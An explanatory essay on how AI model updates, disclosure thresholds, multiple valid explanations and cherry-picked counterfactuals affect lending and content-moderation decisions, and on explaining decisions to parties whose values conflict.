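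Comparing the models' internals might have revealed what had changed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes methods that break a model's internal activity into recognisable features and look for those that differ between versions. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) tested one such method on ten models that had undergone narrow training, for example on false facts, and isolated the features that caused the new behaviour. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends the approach to models with different architectures, which matters when a provider replaces a model instead of retraining it. For a sealed model, though, only the provider can run these comparisons.

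### Reporting each update

Providers could also publish a report with every update, which Hatherley calls dynamic model reporting. An "update card" might list changes in accuracy, training data, known biases and limitations. Average accuracy alone would not be enough, because it can rise even when some answers get worse. *Model ChangeLists* (Eyuboglu, Goel and colleagues, 2024) examined updates to six commercial APIs, three for tagging images and three for answering questions. After an update to GPT-3 in 2022, the average score for its answers rose by 0.038 on a scale from 0 to 1, but while the score improved on 21.2% of questions, it fell on 14%.

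Eyuboglu and colleagues' alternative is a ChangeList, a searchable report of the kinds of input on which performance rose or fell. Software groups similar inputs on which the old and new versions differ, and a person names each group and checks a sample of its members. Across the six updates, they identified more than 100 groups with significant changes, and performance fell in 63 of them. Google's image tagger improved overall between 2020 and 2022, but its accuracy at tagging people in black-and-white pictures fell by 17.7 percentage points, which would have made it worse for a newspaper searching old photographs.

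A ChangeList can show a lender that the new model makes more mistakes about self-employed applicants, but it cannot show why the model refused a particular applicant. Hatherley has the same reservation about update cards, and adds that nobody could maintain them for a system that changes every other day.

### Keeping updates compatible

The need for explanation would be smaller if updates disturbed fewer of the decisions that users have learned to trust. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, measure this with a compatibility score:

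C = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version gets right).

Suppose a diagnostic model is right on 90 of 100 cases. Its update corrects all ten errors but fails on five cases that the old version got right. Accuracy rises to 95%, but the update keeps 85 of the old version's 90 correct answers, so its compatibility is 94%. An update that kept all 90 and fixed five errors would have the same accuracy and a compatibility of 100%.

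The five new errors can outweigh the ten corrections. Suppose a doctor had learned to recognise the ten cases the old model got wrong and always diagnosed them correctly herself, so that together they got all 100 right. If she keeps the same habits after the update, she will accept five wrong diagnoses and gain nothing from the ten corrections, so the team will do worse even though the model is more accurate. Hatherley notes that teams eventually recover as users learn how the new version behaves, but patients may be harmed in the meantime.

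In tests on three high-stakes classification tasks, Bansal and colleagues found that ordinary training does not produce compatible updates. They propose minimising

ordinary error + λ × dissonance,

where dissonance penalises only errors that the old version did not make. Raising λ makes the update more compatible, but according to *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020), it will probably also lower accuracy. A high λ could therefore undermine the purpose of an update meant to correct a model that has gone out of date.

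Calculating compatibility also requires knowing the right answers. Hatherley points out that doctors have no agreed definition of sepsis or agreed test for it. A lender has a similar problem, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Since the score counts only outcomes, an updated model can be perfectly compatible with the old one and still decide for different reasons.

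Because all these remedies have limits, Hatherley concludes that interpretable models may often be the best choice for high-stakes decisions. The lender's update shows the advantage, because "the weight on debt rises from 2 to 2.5" describes the whole change. The applicant may still want to know why the lender made it.

### Which changes need a new review?

Regulators have to decide which updates a company may make without seeking approval again. Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment before it goes on the market. Ferrario and Hatherley explain in *Update Opacity* (2026) that a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. A change is substantial if it alters the system's intended purpose, or if the original assessment did not foresee it and it affects compliance with the high-risk requirements. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the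 provider defined and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial.

The US Food and Drug Administration's framework for medical software that uses machine learning takes a similar approach. A manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan describing the changes it expects to make and how it will keep the device safe and effective while making them. The manufacturer also monitors how the device performs in use. Retraining a stroke model on newer scans could fall within such a plan, but using the model to diagnose a different disease would need a separate review.

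These rules control whether a company may make a change, but an update that stays within what the regulator approved can still confuse the people who rely on the system.

### When should users hear about a change?

Ferrario and Hatherley designed their framework for such permitted but confusing updates. They argue that update opacity can persist even when someone has recorded the change, because the record may be inaccessible, too technical or too long for the person who needs it. Telling users about every change would overload them, so the framework sets a threshold for which changes to tell them about.

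It begins with a trustworthiness profile, a list of the qualities a system needs in its particular use, with a way to measure each. These may include accuracy, robustness, security and effective human oversight. At time t, the measurements form a vector m(t). A function L converts the vector into a level:

T(t) = L(m(t)).

Small movements within a level are acceptable, while a drop to a lower level calls for escalation, such as a return to the old version or a new assessment. If the level stays the same, the provider compares the measurements with those from the system's first deployment, at time t₀, and discloses the update if

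Δ(m(t₀), m(t)) > ε,

where Δ measures the size of the change and ε is the threshold.

Suppose a lender's highest level requires 85% accuracy overall and 80% for applicants over 60. An update raises overall accuracy from 90% to 91% but lowers accuracy for the older group from 88% to 83%. Both figures still meet the requirements, so the level doesn't change. If Δ is the sum of the absolute differences, it is 1 + 5 = 6 points, which is above a disclosure threshold of 4. If the profile included only overall accuracy, Δ would be 1 and staff would not be told about the change.

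Because the baseline is fixed, Δ returns to zero and triggers no notice if the next update restores the original figures, even though staff may have spent months adjusting to the altered version. The framework does not address this problem. Comparing each update with the version users were last notified about would fix it and would still catch small changes that add up.

Ferrario and Hatherley illustrate the framework with a hypothetical system that helps emergency doctors decide whether to treat a stroke patient on site, transfer her to a specialist centre or keep her under observation. New software on the hospitals' scanners alters the images, so the provider retrains the model. Accuracy rises slightly and the system stays at its highest level, but it now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients with moderate symptoms. Experienced staff notice the change but don't know why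 it happened.

The system has one threshold for disclosure, and the form of the notice depends on the user. A short banner in the program doctors already use warns them that recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from before. One click shows which recommendations changed, for whom and in which direction. Managers get a structured summary, and auditors get the full record of the update and its tests.

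The notice also matters if something goes wrong. Suppose a junior doctor, unaware of the update, keeps a patient under observation who should have been transferred, and the patient gets worse. The provider can show that the system met its requirements, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff, but neither can show that the doctor knew about the change. Under the framework, the hospital would have had to acknowledge a notice. If the provider had classified the change as below the threshold, it would have had to answer for that classification.

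### Notices triggered by the change itself

Abraham and Bucknall found that outsiders can't match published safety tests to the models they use, and propose three kinds of trigger for hosted models.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift in benchmark scores or refusals, or a new dangerous capability | Evaluate the system again in full |
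| Drift | Replies to a large set of prompts move beyond a threshold | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to a part such as the system prompt, safety classifier, retrieval or routing | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

The capability and drift triggers, like Ferrario and Hatherley's rule, depend on measured effects, but the component trigger does not. If a lender's supplier edits the model's hidden instructions about missing documents, it must disclose the edit even if its test prompts contain no incomplete applications.

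Any numerical threshold involves a choice about whose problems count. In the lending example, a threshold of 10 instead of 4 would have left staff unaware that the model had become less accurate for older applicants. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that their system rests on such choices and offer their thresholds only as illustrations. Ferrario and Hatherley want providers to justify and document their choices case by case. Others can then criticize those choices, but a provider that sets its own threshold has a reason to set it high. A regulator or the deployer should at least have to agree to the threshold before the provider knows which updates it would catch. The component trigger needs no numerical threshold, but someone still has to decide which components count.

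A provider can also tune its updates to score well on the prompts or measures that trigger disclosure, while the system changes elsewhere. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the tests regularly and letting qualified outsiders use private ones, but they accept that this would only reduce the problem. Ferrario and Hatherley's rule is at least as vulnerable, because the provider knows the profile in advance and may take the measurements itself. Tuning can't disable the component trigger, but a provider could leave a change out of the log. The monitoring methods described earlier might catch the omission if the change is large enough to affect the replies they track.

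The component trigger is the most likely to produce more notices than anyone will read, because a provider may adjust its prompts and routing often. That is a reason to notify users of fewer changes, but providers should still record them all. A full log would help an auditor investigate a particular refusal, even if the lender's staff saw only the few changes that passed a threshold.

No one knows whether staff would read even those few. Ferrario and Hatherley argue that too much information defeats its purpose, but they have not tested their banner on doctors. They also go too far in claiming that users who acknowledge a notice will rely on the system appropriately in later decisions. A doctor in an emergency can dismiss a banner without taking it in. A better test would show doctors cases that the update affects, with and without the banner, and measure whether the banner helps them decide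 when to follow the new recommendation.

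## Why can one decision have several valid explanations, and who chooses among them?

Under its original rule, the lender scored applicants as income minus twice debt. It refused an applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 10, who scored 10. A reference applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 5 scored 30, and feature attribution assigned half of the 20-point difference to income and half to debt. But other combinations of income and debt also give a score of 30, and the attributions depend on which reference applicant the lender picks.

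| Reference applicant | Attributed to income | Attributed to debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income 40, debt 5 | −10 | −10 |
| Income 30, debt 0 | 0 | −20 |
| Income 50, debt 10 | −20 | 0 |

All of these rows are correct, because each explains her score against a different baseline. The first explains why she scored lower than someone who earns more and owes less. The second compares her with someone who has the same income and no debt, and the third with someone who has the same debt and a higher income. A lender that would rather discuss her debts than her income can choose the second baseline without telling her anything false.

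A single output from one model can have several valid but different explanations, which is called explanation multiplicity. The baseline is only one source of this multiplicity.

### Where the different explanations come from

The choice of method can also change the explanation. For the lender's score, LIME would fit coefficients of about 1 for income and −2 for debt and rank debt first, while SHAP with the first baseline gives a tie. They differ because LIME describes how the score changes near the applicant, while SHAP describes how her score differs from the baseline. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) ran four methods on a model that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. For one person, a version of SHAP gave a large share to age, while DiCE, a counterfactual method, gave the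 largest share to capital gains.

Random sampling also produces different explanations. SHAP's background population is usually a random sample, because running the model on everyone would take too long. For the lender's rule, only the sample's averages matter. If the sample has an average income of 39 and an average debt of 6, the refused applicant's attributions are −9 for income and −8 for debt. If another sample averages 38 and 5, the attributions are −8 and −10. The main reason switches from income to debt, although neither the applicant nor the model has changed.

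Counterfactuals leave even more choice. An income of 40 or a debt of 5 would have won approval, and so would an income of 34 with a debt of 7, or countless other combinations. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactuals for each applicant in the German credit data. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) shows how different they can be. For one refused applicant in an Australian credit dataset, one algorithm changed only the entry for her bank account, another changed only the entry for other investments, and a third changed all 14 features, including sex.

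All this can happen with a single fixed model, so it comes on top of any disagreement between different models.

### How much explanations disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 said they had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. They called it disagreement when methods gave different top features, a different order, or opposite signs for the same feature, but not when only the numbers differed, since each method has its own scale. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. In a separate survey of data scientists, 86% said they resolved such conflicts with ad hoc rules or didn't know how to resolve them.

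That work compared different methods, but Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* that runs of SHAP alone can differ substantially. They used five kinds of model and four datasets, of which two were about credit, one about income and one about diabetes. For each person, they kept the model fixed and ran SHAP five times, which gave ten pairs of runs to compare. Each run used a new background sample of 100 people, a size that SHAP's tutorials often use.

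They measured the differences in several ways. One was the ordinary distance between the two lists of attributions. Another compared only the top three features. If A and B are the top-three sets from two runs, their Jaccard distance is

J = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

The measure is 0 if the two sets of features are the same and 1 if they share no features. If one of the three features is replaced, it is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. The researchers also compared the whole rankings, giving more weight to the top. For each measure, they simulated random explanations to estimate what a large difference would look like.

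By ordinary distance, almost no pair of runs differed by more than this reference. The top features were much less stable, as these results for FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data, show:

| Dataset | People tested | Pairs with a different top three | Pairs with a different top feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 198 | 28% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | 79 | 30% | 5.9% |
| ACS Income | 9,192 | 24% | Not given |
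| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 49% | 42.9% |

The two measures are compatible because small changes in the numbers can reorder features with similar attributions, as a shift of one or two points did for the lender's applicant. But refusal letters usually list the main reasons without the numbers, so the applicant sees the part of the explanation that varies most.

The high rates for Give Me Some Credit may overstate the problem for people a lender refuses. Only 6.7% of people in that dataset fell seriously behind on payments, so most of the explanations are for low-risk people, whose attributions may all have been small.

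The explanation for a confident prediction can still change from run to run, although explanations generally varied less when the model was confident. FT-Transformer gave one German Credit applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk, yet no two of the five runs produced the same top three features. In one run they were loan size, existing credits and loan duration, and in another they were savings, checking account and credit history. This was an extreme case, as the typical applicant in that dataset had three features that reached the top three in at least four of the five runs.

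Increasing the background sample from 100 people to 1,600 reduced the share of pairs with different top threes from 49% to 19% for Give Me Some Credit. K-means replaces the random sample with a set of representative points, which removes most of the variation between runs. But those points are a different baseline, so the explanations can be stable and still consistently far from the one they are meant to approximate. For a decision tree on the same data, the k-means top three differed from the one based on the full training data 89% of the time, compared with 6% for random samples.

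### Cherry-picking

Random variation favours nobody in particular, but a provider can take advantage of it by choosing the explanation that suits it best. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, give this practice a precise definition. A specification consists of the models, the explanation methods and a ranking rule, such as "fewest features changed". Together they produce a set of possible explanations for each person x and put them in order. An explanation e is cherry-picked if

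rank_x(e) > 1,

which means that the specification ranks another explanation above it. A cherry-picked explanation can be perfectly true.

In one of the paper's examples, a lender refuses a woman of 30 with a temporary job. Two of the possible counterfactuals are:

| | Income (€) | Sex | Job | Age | Features changed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 25,000 | Female | Temporary | 30 | | |
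| First counterfactual | 28,000 | Male | Temporary | 30 | 2 | 1.044 |
| Second counterfactual | 26,000 | Female | Permanent | 31 | 3 | 1.025 |

If the lender ranks counterfactuals by the number of features changed, the first comes top, and giving her the second is cherry-picking. But the lender can look at the candidates, choose the second, and then announce that it ranks them by distance with all features on a common scale, which puts the second top. Both rules are reasonable, but the switch hides that her sex affected the decision. Hinns and colleagues call this omittance, because the lender leaves out the rule it really used.

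How much an auditor can detect depends on her access to the procedure.

| What the auditor has | What she can find out |
|---|---|
| The full stated procedure, with the model, code, random seeds and ranking rule | Whether the explanations follow that procedure, but not whether the provider tried others and dropped them |
| Part of the procedure, for example without the seeds | Some inconsistencies, though ordinary variation can hide deliberate selection |
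| Only the explanations | Almost nothing, unless they contradict a known limit on the model |

The researchers tested the first level with a model that predicts income from census data. They ran DiCE with ten random seeds for each person, while a simulated provider secretly avoided counterfactuals that changed sex, marital status or relationship. When the provider claimed to rank by distance, an auditor with full access who repeated the procedure could see that some of its explanations were not the best available. When it claimed to rank by the number of features changed, she found no discrepancies among the first ten people but eight among the first 100. If she had drawn ten of those 100 people at random, she would have missed all eight about 42% of the time. With 50 people, she would have missed them only about 0.3% of the time.

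Without the seeds, she can't reproduce individual explanations. She can check their average quality, but that would not reveal whether the provider had banned changes to sensitive features. Such a ban removes options, but it doesn't always make explanations worse. The researchers compared 100 pairs of runs, with and without the ban, and in 25 of them the explanations under the ban changed fewer features on average. DiCE stops at the first counterfactual it finds, so removing options can lead it to a simpler one.

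An auditor who sees only the explanations needs some luck to find an inconsistency. For example, a lender might say it uses a linear model, while its explanations imply that a higher income helps women and hurts men. No ordinary linear model of income and sex could produce that pattern, so something in the lender's account must be wrong.

### When provider and recipient want different things

Bordt and colleagues argue that this freedom of choice makes post-hoc explanations unsuitable for the law's purposes. They distinguish cooperative settings, such as a company debugging its own model, from adversarial ones, such as a refused loan. In a cooperative setting, everyone wants the most informative explanation. After a refusal, the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the lender, so the lender would prefer one she can't contest.

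This conflict matters more because nobody can check the lender's explanation against a single correct one. They argue that a complicated model has no unique "true reason" for its output, and that the lender can influence the explanation through its choice of method, settings, model and reference data. In one of the paper's simulations, comparing a person with the whole dataset instead of with her own group moved the attribution almost completely from one feature to another. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) reports that providers can also deliberately use explanations to make a discriminatory model look fair.

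Finally, Bordt and colleagues argue that an outside examiner must be able to query the model to check whether an explanation matches it at all. With that access, she can test the model for discrimination directly and ignore the lender's explanation. They conclude that explanations are useful for debugging and research but of very limited use between parties with opposing interests.

The argument for testing a model directly is strong when the concern is discrimination. In the cherry-picking experiment, the auditor had to reconstruct ten counterfactuals per person to discover that the provider was keeping sensitive features out of its explanations. Submitting the same cases with the sex changed would have tested the model's use of sex directly, whatever explanations the provider had chosen.

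The argument is weaker for recourse, because a decision can have several valid explanations and still have false ones. It would still be false to tell the lender's applicant that a longer job tenure would have won approval. A cherry-picked counterfactual still describes a change that would have worked. In another example from Hinns and colleagues, a lender tells Alice that she needed a higher income and two more years of work, and hides that being a man would have been enough. She gets the raise, applies again two years later, and is approved. Because of the explanation, she has lost two years and perhaps a discrimination claim, but the advice was good. The last step of the argument also assumes an examiner who can query the model. Alice can't, so she has no test of her own to use in place of the explanation.

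Even an honestly chosen explanation may be weak grounds for challenging a decision. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that a conflict between an explanation and human intuition reveals an error somewhere, but does not justify overturning the decision. The paper instead considers whether equally good models from the same selection process would have produced a different decision.

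### Fixing the method in advance

One way to remove the lender's freedom to choose among explanations is to fix the procedure before the lender sees the application. Hinns and colleagues recommend that providers disclose the whole procedure, including the random seeds and the computing budget, and that sectors such as banking agree on common standards. If a method uses randomness, the rules should set the seeds in advance or require averaging the results over several seeds.

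ExpProof, the cryptographic system described earlier, responds directly to Bordt and colleagues. Yadav and colleagues, who built it, point out that an adversary could choose an explanation method's settings to make discriminatory predictions seem benign. Their system fixes the settings before applications arrive, so the bank can't adjust them for a particular applicant.

The bank may still choose the settings it fixes. A lender that always compares applicants with someone who has the same income and no debt would follow its published method perfectly and never attribute a refusal to low income. Fixing the seed has a similar weakness, because it makes an explanation repeatable without making it representative. The applicant with the 94% prediction would always get the same one of her five lists.

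A developer can also narrow the choice of explanations while building the model. Madsen and colleagues use the same list of concepts, the same baseline and the same way of adding up contributions for every model their training procedure can produce. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes letting developers control during training how much explanation methods disagree. Neither approach helps a bank that rents a finished model. Even when methods agree, they may all leave out the comparison that matters to the applicant.

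### Publishing the range

Hwang and colleagues would rather report the variation than hide it behind one run. Their report for the applicant with the 94% prediction includes these results:

| Feature | Range of ranks in five runs | Runs in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Savings | 1–4 | 3 |
| Checking account | 1–5 | 3 |
| Loan amount | 1–6 | 3 |
| Credit history | 3–11 | 3 |
| Loan duration | 2–5 | 2 |
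| Existing credits | 2–11 | 1 |

Such a report would stop a lender from presenting one convenient run as the only explanation. It can also take little computing time. In one of the study's setups, producing one explanation for each of 9,000 people took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds per person, so five runs would take less than a minute per person. A bank that pays for each query to a hosted model would face a much higher cost, because one such explanation can require about 100,000 queries (1,024 combinations of features, each with 100 background people).

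The table shows the applicant that no feature was consistently among the main reasons, but she still doesn't know what to change or contest. The researchers acknowledge that how to communicate this variation to non-experts remains an open question.

The range also covers only one source of multiplicity, since all five runs use the same method and sample from the same population. A lender could add results for other baselines, but it would have to choose which ones. Sending each applicant more than 100 counterfactuals would not be useful, so the lender would have to select a few and could again leave out the embarrassing ones.

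### Letting someone else choose

The applicant could make the choice herself. She might ask the lender to compare her with approved customers who have her income, or tell it what she can change and ask for the smallest change that would get her approved. If she can pay off debt but can't earn more, the answer is to reduce her debt to 5. This works well for recourse, because she knows her circumstances better than the lender.

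Asking questions works less well for discovering discrimination, because Alice has to know what to ask, and she had no particular reason to ask about her sex. A lender that wants to keep its rule secret may also limit her questions, which makes it more important to ask the right one first.

Goethals and colleagues want governments and policymakers to decide which method to use in which situation. They also want the people affected to have a say and independent auditors to check compliance. They expect agreement to take time, so in the meantime they would require providers to disclose their method and settings. Disclosure would make it harder for a provider to keep switching methods, though they accept that it would leave some room for manipulation. The cherry-picking experiment supports their caution, because the simulated provider disclosed a complete and plausible procedure, and an audit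 of ten people didn't reveal that its ranking rule was false.

A regulator has less reason than a lender to hide a discriminatory rule, but it knows less about each applicant, and a standard that suits most people will suit some badly. It would also have to decide whether to compare the refused applicant with a typical customer or with someone who has the same income. Both comparisons are correct, so running SHAP more often can't settle the choice. The regulator would have to decide what a lender owes the people it refuses, and those people may disagree about that.

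## How can a decision be explained to people whose values conflict?

People who agree on every fact about a model may still want explanations of its decisions to serve different ends. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin made a similar distinction at the start of his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*. He argued that when people agree on ends, the only questions left are about means, which experts or machines can answer, but that disagreements about ends are political.

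### Several values and no master value

Berlin was a value pluralist, which means he didn't think all values reduce to a single one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006, revised 2023) contrasts this view with monism. A monist who thinks only happiness matters in itself can still value free speech and safety, but only for the happiness they bring. When free speech and safety conflict, this monist faces a difficult calculation with a correct answer. A pluralist thinks each matters in its own right, and that more of one may not make up for losing the other.

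Berlin thought that people could never avoid such losses entirely. He rejected the idea that all values fit on one scale, which would reduce moral choice to calculation. In *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, he wrote that strict justice can clash with mercy in a particular case, and that this doesn't make either value false.

The encyclopedia also describes an argument from regret. Someone can make the right choice and still reasonably regret what she gave up. That regret would be strange if there were only one value, since she would have chosen more of it over less. An explanation that mentions only the value the decision favored therefore leaves out what was given up, even when the decision was right.

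If pluralism is true, reasonable and well-informed people can go on disagreeing, so a provider shouldn't assume that anyone who rejects its explanation has misunderstood it. But pluralism is a claim about values, and it doesn't determine whether people agree. Two pluralists may agree on how to resolve a particular conflict, and two monists may disagree about what makes people happy.

### A removed post

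Suppose a man posts "Councillor Reed is a parasite. Drive her out of town" on a social media platform. A classifier gives the post a harassment score of 0.84 out of 1, and the platform removes anything that scores 0.80 or more. The platform then tests two changes to the post. Replacing "parasite" with "disgrace" lowers the score to 0.52, so the post would stay up. Deleting the second sentence lowers the score only to 0.81, so the platform would still remove the post. Everyone involved accepts these figures.

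| Party | What the rule should do | What they ask |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Leave room for harsh criticism of officials | Why did a post calling the mayor a crook stay up? |
| Councillor | Protect people from degrading abuse | Why did this one stay up for six hours? |
| Platform | Be simple enough to apply to millions of posts | Why did it score 0.84 and not below 0.80? |
| Regulator | Treat all users equally | Does the classifier remove some groups' posts more often? |

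Attributing the removal to the word "parasite" settles none of the dispute between the author and the councillor. Both agree that the word was decisive, but the author says that political criticism is often harsh, while the councillor says that this kind of language drives people out of politics. They disagree about the platform's rule, which the classifier applied correctly. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) makes the general point that a system can be accurate and transparent and still serve one group at another's expense.

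Part of the problem is that these people lack information. The author may not know which word mattered, and the regulator needs error rates for thousands of posts, which would be of little use to the author. One way to separate missing information from a conflict of values is to imagine that each party has read and understood everyone else's explanation. If a complaint would then disappear, the person who made it needed information. The author's complaint would remain, because he would know why the post scored 0.84 and still think the platform should have left it up.

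### Where values enter an explanation

The four questions in the table are all requests for reasons, but each involves a different contrast. Even a platform with nothing to hide has to decide which of these questions its explanation will answer.

Values also determine which features count as relevant. Sullivan (2022), in *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem*, compares the COMPAS parole score with an imagined model that predicts cancer risk. Suppose both use a person's postcode. Living in a certain area raises the risk of arrest because of how the police patrol it, and the risk of cancer because of an old toxic-waste site. A doctor can reasonably explain a decision to screen someone by citing cancer rates in her area, but local crime rates would not be an adequate reason for a judge to deny parole, because the prisoner could reply that the decision should depend on what he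 himself would do.

An attribution may omit the feature that people are arguing about. The post's author thinks Reed's public office matters most. If the classifier reads only the post and has no information about who holds office, her office itself gets no score, so an explanation that lists every word in order of influence can still omit his main point. Treating a feature as changeable also involves a judgment. He could easily replace "parasite", but he disputes that he should have to.

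The platform must also decide how much error to tolerate. Suppose it tests two thresholds on a sample of posts:

| Removal threshold | Acceptable posts removed | Abusive posts missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 30 | 50 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 120 |

The higher threshold would spare 20 acceptable posts, perhaps including this one, but let through 70 more abusive ones. If each wrongful removal does harm a and each missed abusive post does harm b, raising the threshold reduces total harm only if 20a > 70b, or a > 3.5b. By choosing 0.80, the platform acts as if one wrongful removal were no worse than 3.5 missed abusive posts. Some pluralists would deny that any such ratio between the two harms exists, but the platform can't set a threshold without implying one. Even the error counts depend on someone's judgment of which posts are abusive, and the author and the councillor would label this post differently.

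Sullivan argues that the consequences of error also affect how much evidence people need before they use a model to explain the world. In one of her examples, researchers trained a neural network to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. A simpler model trained on the same data learned to predict a lower risk for patients with asthma, who did well because hospitals put them straight into intensive care. The researchers inferred that the network had probably learned the same pattern, so they did not put the network into use. A similar doubt about a model that recommends news articles would matter much less.

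Finally, someone may have to give up some privacy. The author wants to know who reported him and to see similar posts that stayed up. If the councillor reported the post, naming her could expose her to more abuse, and the similar posts may contain other people's personal details. The regulator could check both without showing them to the author, but then he would have to trust the regulator.

### Tailoring the explanation

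A provider can tailor its explanations when people need different information. Sullivan imagines a housing website that recommends flats because "users like you" chose them. Thijs has at least six months to find a flat, and that explanation may be enough for him. Zoe needs a flat quickly and knows that such systems can filter by race or nationality, so she needs to know what makes another user "like" her. But someone else could face the same risk without knowing about it, so a provider can't rely on people to ask for the detail they need.

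*Who Are You Explaining To?* (Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) presents XstrAI, a system that turns one set of SHAP values into separate texts for patients, clinicians and data scientists. It stores the prediction and its attributions in a fixed record. One language-model agent plans what to emphasise for the reader, another writes the text, and a third checks the text against the record and can return it at most twice. In one stroke case, the checker rejected a patient's text that listed hypertension among the reasons for a positive prediction, although hypertension had counted against that prediction.

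The researchers tested XstrAI on predictions of diabetes and stroke. Three other language models matched every text to its intended audience. The human evidence is thin because only 15 people rated the texts, five for each audience, and laypeople stood in for patients. The laypeople rated the texts an average of 4.2 out of 5 for being understandable but only 3.0 for increasing their trust in the system.

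The texts written for patients moved features that a patient can change, such as body mass index, up by an average of 0.62 places in the order of importance, and moved features that a patient can't change, such as age, down by 0.31. They also scored 0.698 on a measure of whether the text preserves the direction of each feature's effect, compared with 1.000 for the other two audiences. Vague wording may account for some of this shortfall. The shortfall can be avoided when writing for patients, because a single prompt that told the model who the reader was produced text that scored 0.99.

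Putting body mass index above age reflects a judgment that patients should first see what they can act on. It may be a good judgment, but a patient who wants to know the main reason for her score may get an answer that differs from her doctor's.

The larger objection is that tailoring can hide a conflict. The platform could send the author advice on wording and the councillor an account of how it protects public figures. Both texts could be true and well received, but neither reader would learn that the rule favours the councillor's interests over the author's, so neither could challenge that choice.

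### Displaying the disagreement

Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Sees the Risk?*, look for conflicts between the groups an AI system affects. For each of three systems, they asked GPT-4o to list those groups, such as surgeons, nurses and patients for a diagnostic assistant. They described each system from each group's position, reworded the description in six ways, and had a language model select risks from a catalogue. They kept a risk for a group only if the model selected it for every wording that produced any risks. They counted a conflict when they kept a risk for some groups but not for others.

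| AI system | Groups | Risks | Risks in conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud detection | 8 | 30 | 20 (67%) |
| Autonomous vehicle | 9 | 25 | 14 (56%) |
| Medical diagnosis | 9 | 47 | 10 (21%) |

Another tool then explains each group's verdict with a rule that has an IF clause for the supporting reason and a DESPITE clause for the reason against. In the case of the post, the author's rule might be to leave it up IF its target holds public office, DESPITE degrading language. The councillor's might be to remove it IF it contains degrading language, DESPITE her public office. The system scores such a pair as

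C = max[sim(IF₁, DESPITE₂), sim(IF₂, DESPITE₁)],

where sim measures how similar two clauses are in meaning. A high score means that both sides have the same consideration in mind but draw opposite conclusions from it. An interactive diagram links the groups in conflict and highlights the matching clauses. For the post, it would show that the dispute is about how to weigh public office against degrading language, which a list of influential words would not.

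The conflict rates are much less informative, because no real surgeon or patient took part. Conflicts can also arise by chance, because a risk is kept only if the model selects it under all six wordings. Suppose the model selects a certain risk for 90% of wordings, whichever group it is considering. If the omissions are independent, the risk will be kept only 53% of the time (0.9⁶). With nine groups, it would almost certainly be kept for some and dropped for others, even though the model had treated them all alike.

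The method would be more convincing if real people wrote the rules. A platform could also disclose the conflict in its explanation. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) uses content moderation as an example of conflicting values and argues that explanations should include the trade-off behind a decision. The platform might write that it removes degrading language about officials even though this suppresses some political criticism. It should present this trade-off as its own choice, since there may be no sign that the classifier weighed one value against the other.

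The best objection is that explaining a disagreement clearly doesn't resolve it. The author could read the platform's statement, agree that it is accurate, and still ask what gives the platform the right to make that choice.

### Reasons that everyone could accept

*Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (Binns, 2017) holds that an accountable decision-maker must justify its system to the people affected, and may face a sanction if the justification is inadequate. But the two sides may disagree about what counts as adequate. Accountability becomes a formality if the decision-maker's standards prevail, but if the standards of the person affected prevail, that person can reject even a careful and fair decision.

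Binns proposes to resolve value conflicts through public reason, the principle that rules must be justifiable on grounds that all reasonable people could accept. The idea comes from political philosophy, where it limits how a state may use its power. For example, a state can't justify coercing atheists by citing Catholic doctrine, even if the doctrine is true. Binns extends the idea to companies, though he accepts that they may face weaker demands than governments.

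Public reason would rule out some arguments on both sides. The platform couldn't defend the removal by saying that Reed's party deserves more protection than its rivals, and the author couldn't demand that his post stay up because his own party is right. Public reason also draws attention to a system's purpose. Binns points out that knowing whether a search engine favours popular or authentic results may matter more than knowing how it finds them. This is useful when a model is sealed, because the platform can state and defend the purpose of its harassment rule without revealing the classifier.

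But public reason may not decide the case. Free speech and protection from abuse are both principles that reasonable people share, so the author and the councillor can each make an acceptable argument. Public reason excludes bad reasons without ranking the good ones. Widely shared principles can also contain widely shared prejudices. Binns expects common principles to emerge from deliberation between equal citizens, and calls public reason only a partial answer.

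### A say in the categories

If shared principles don't settle what counts as harassment, someone still has to decide. Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, distinguishes two ways of including different views. Outcome pluralism concerns what a system produces, such as a range of answers. Procedural pluralism gives affected people authority over how the system works, including its categories, evidence and appeals process.

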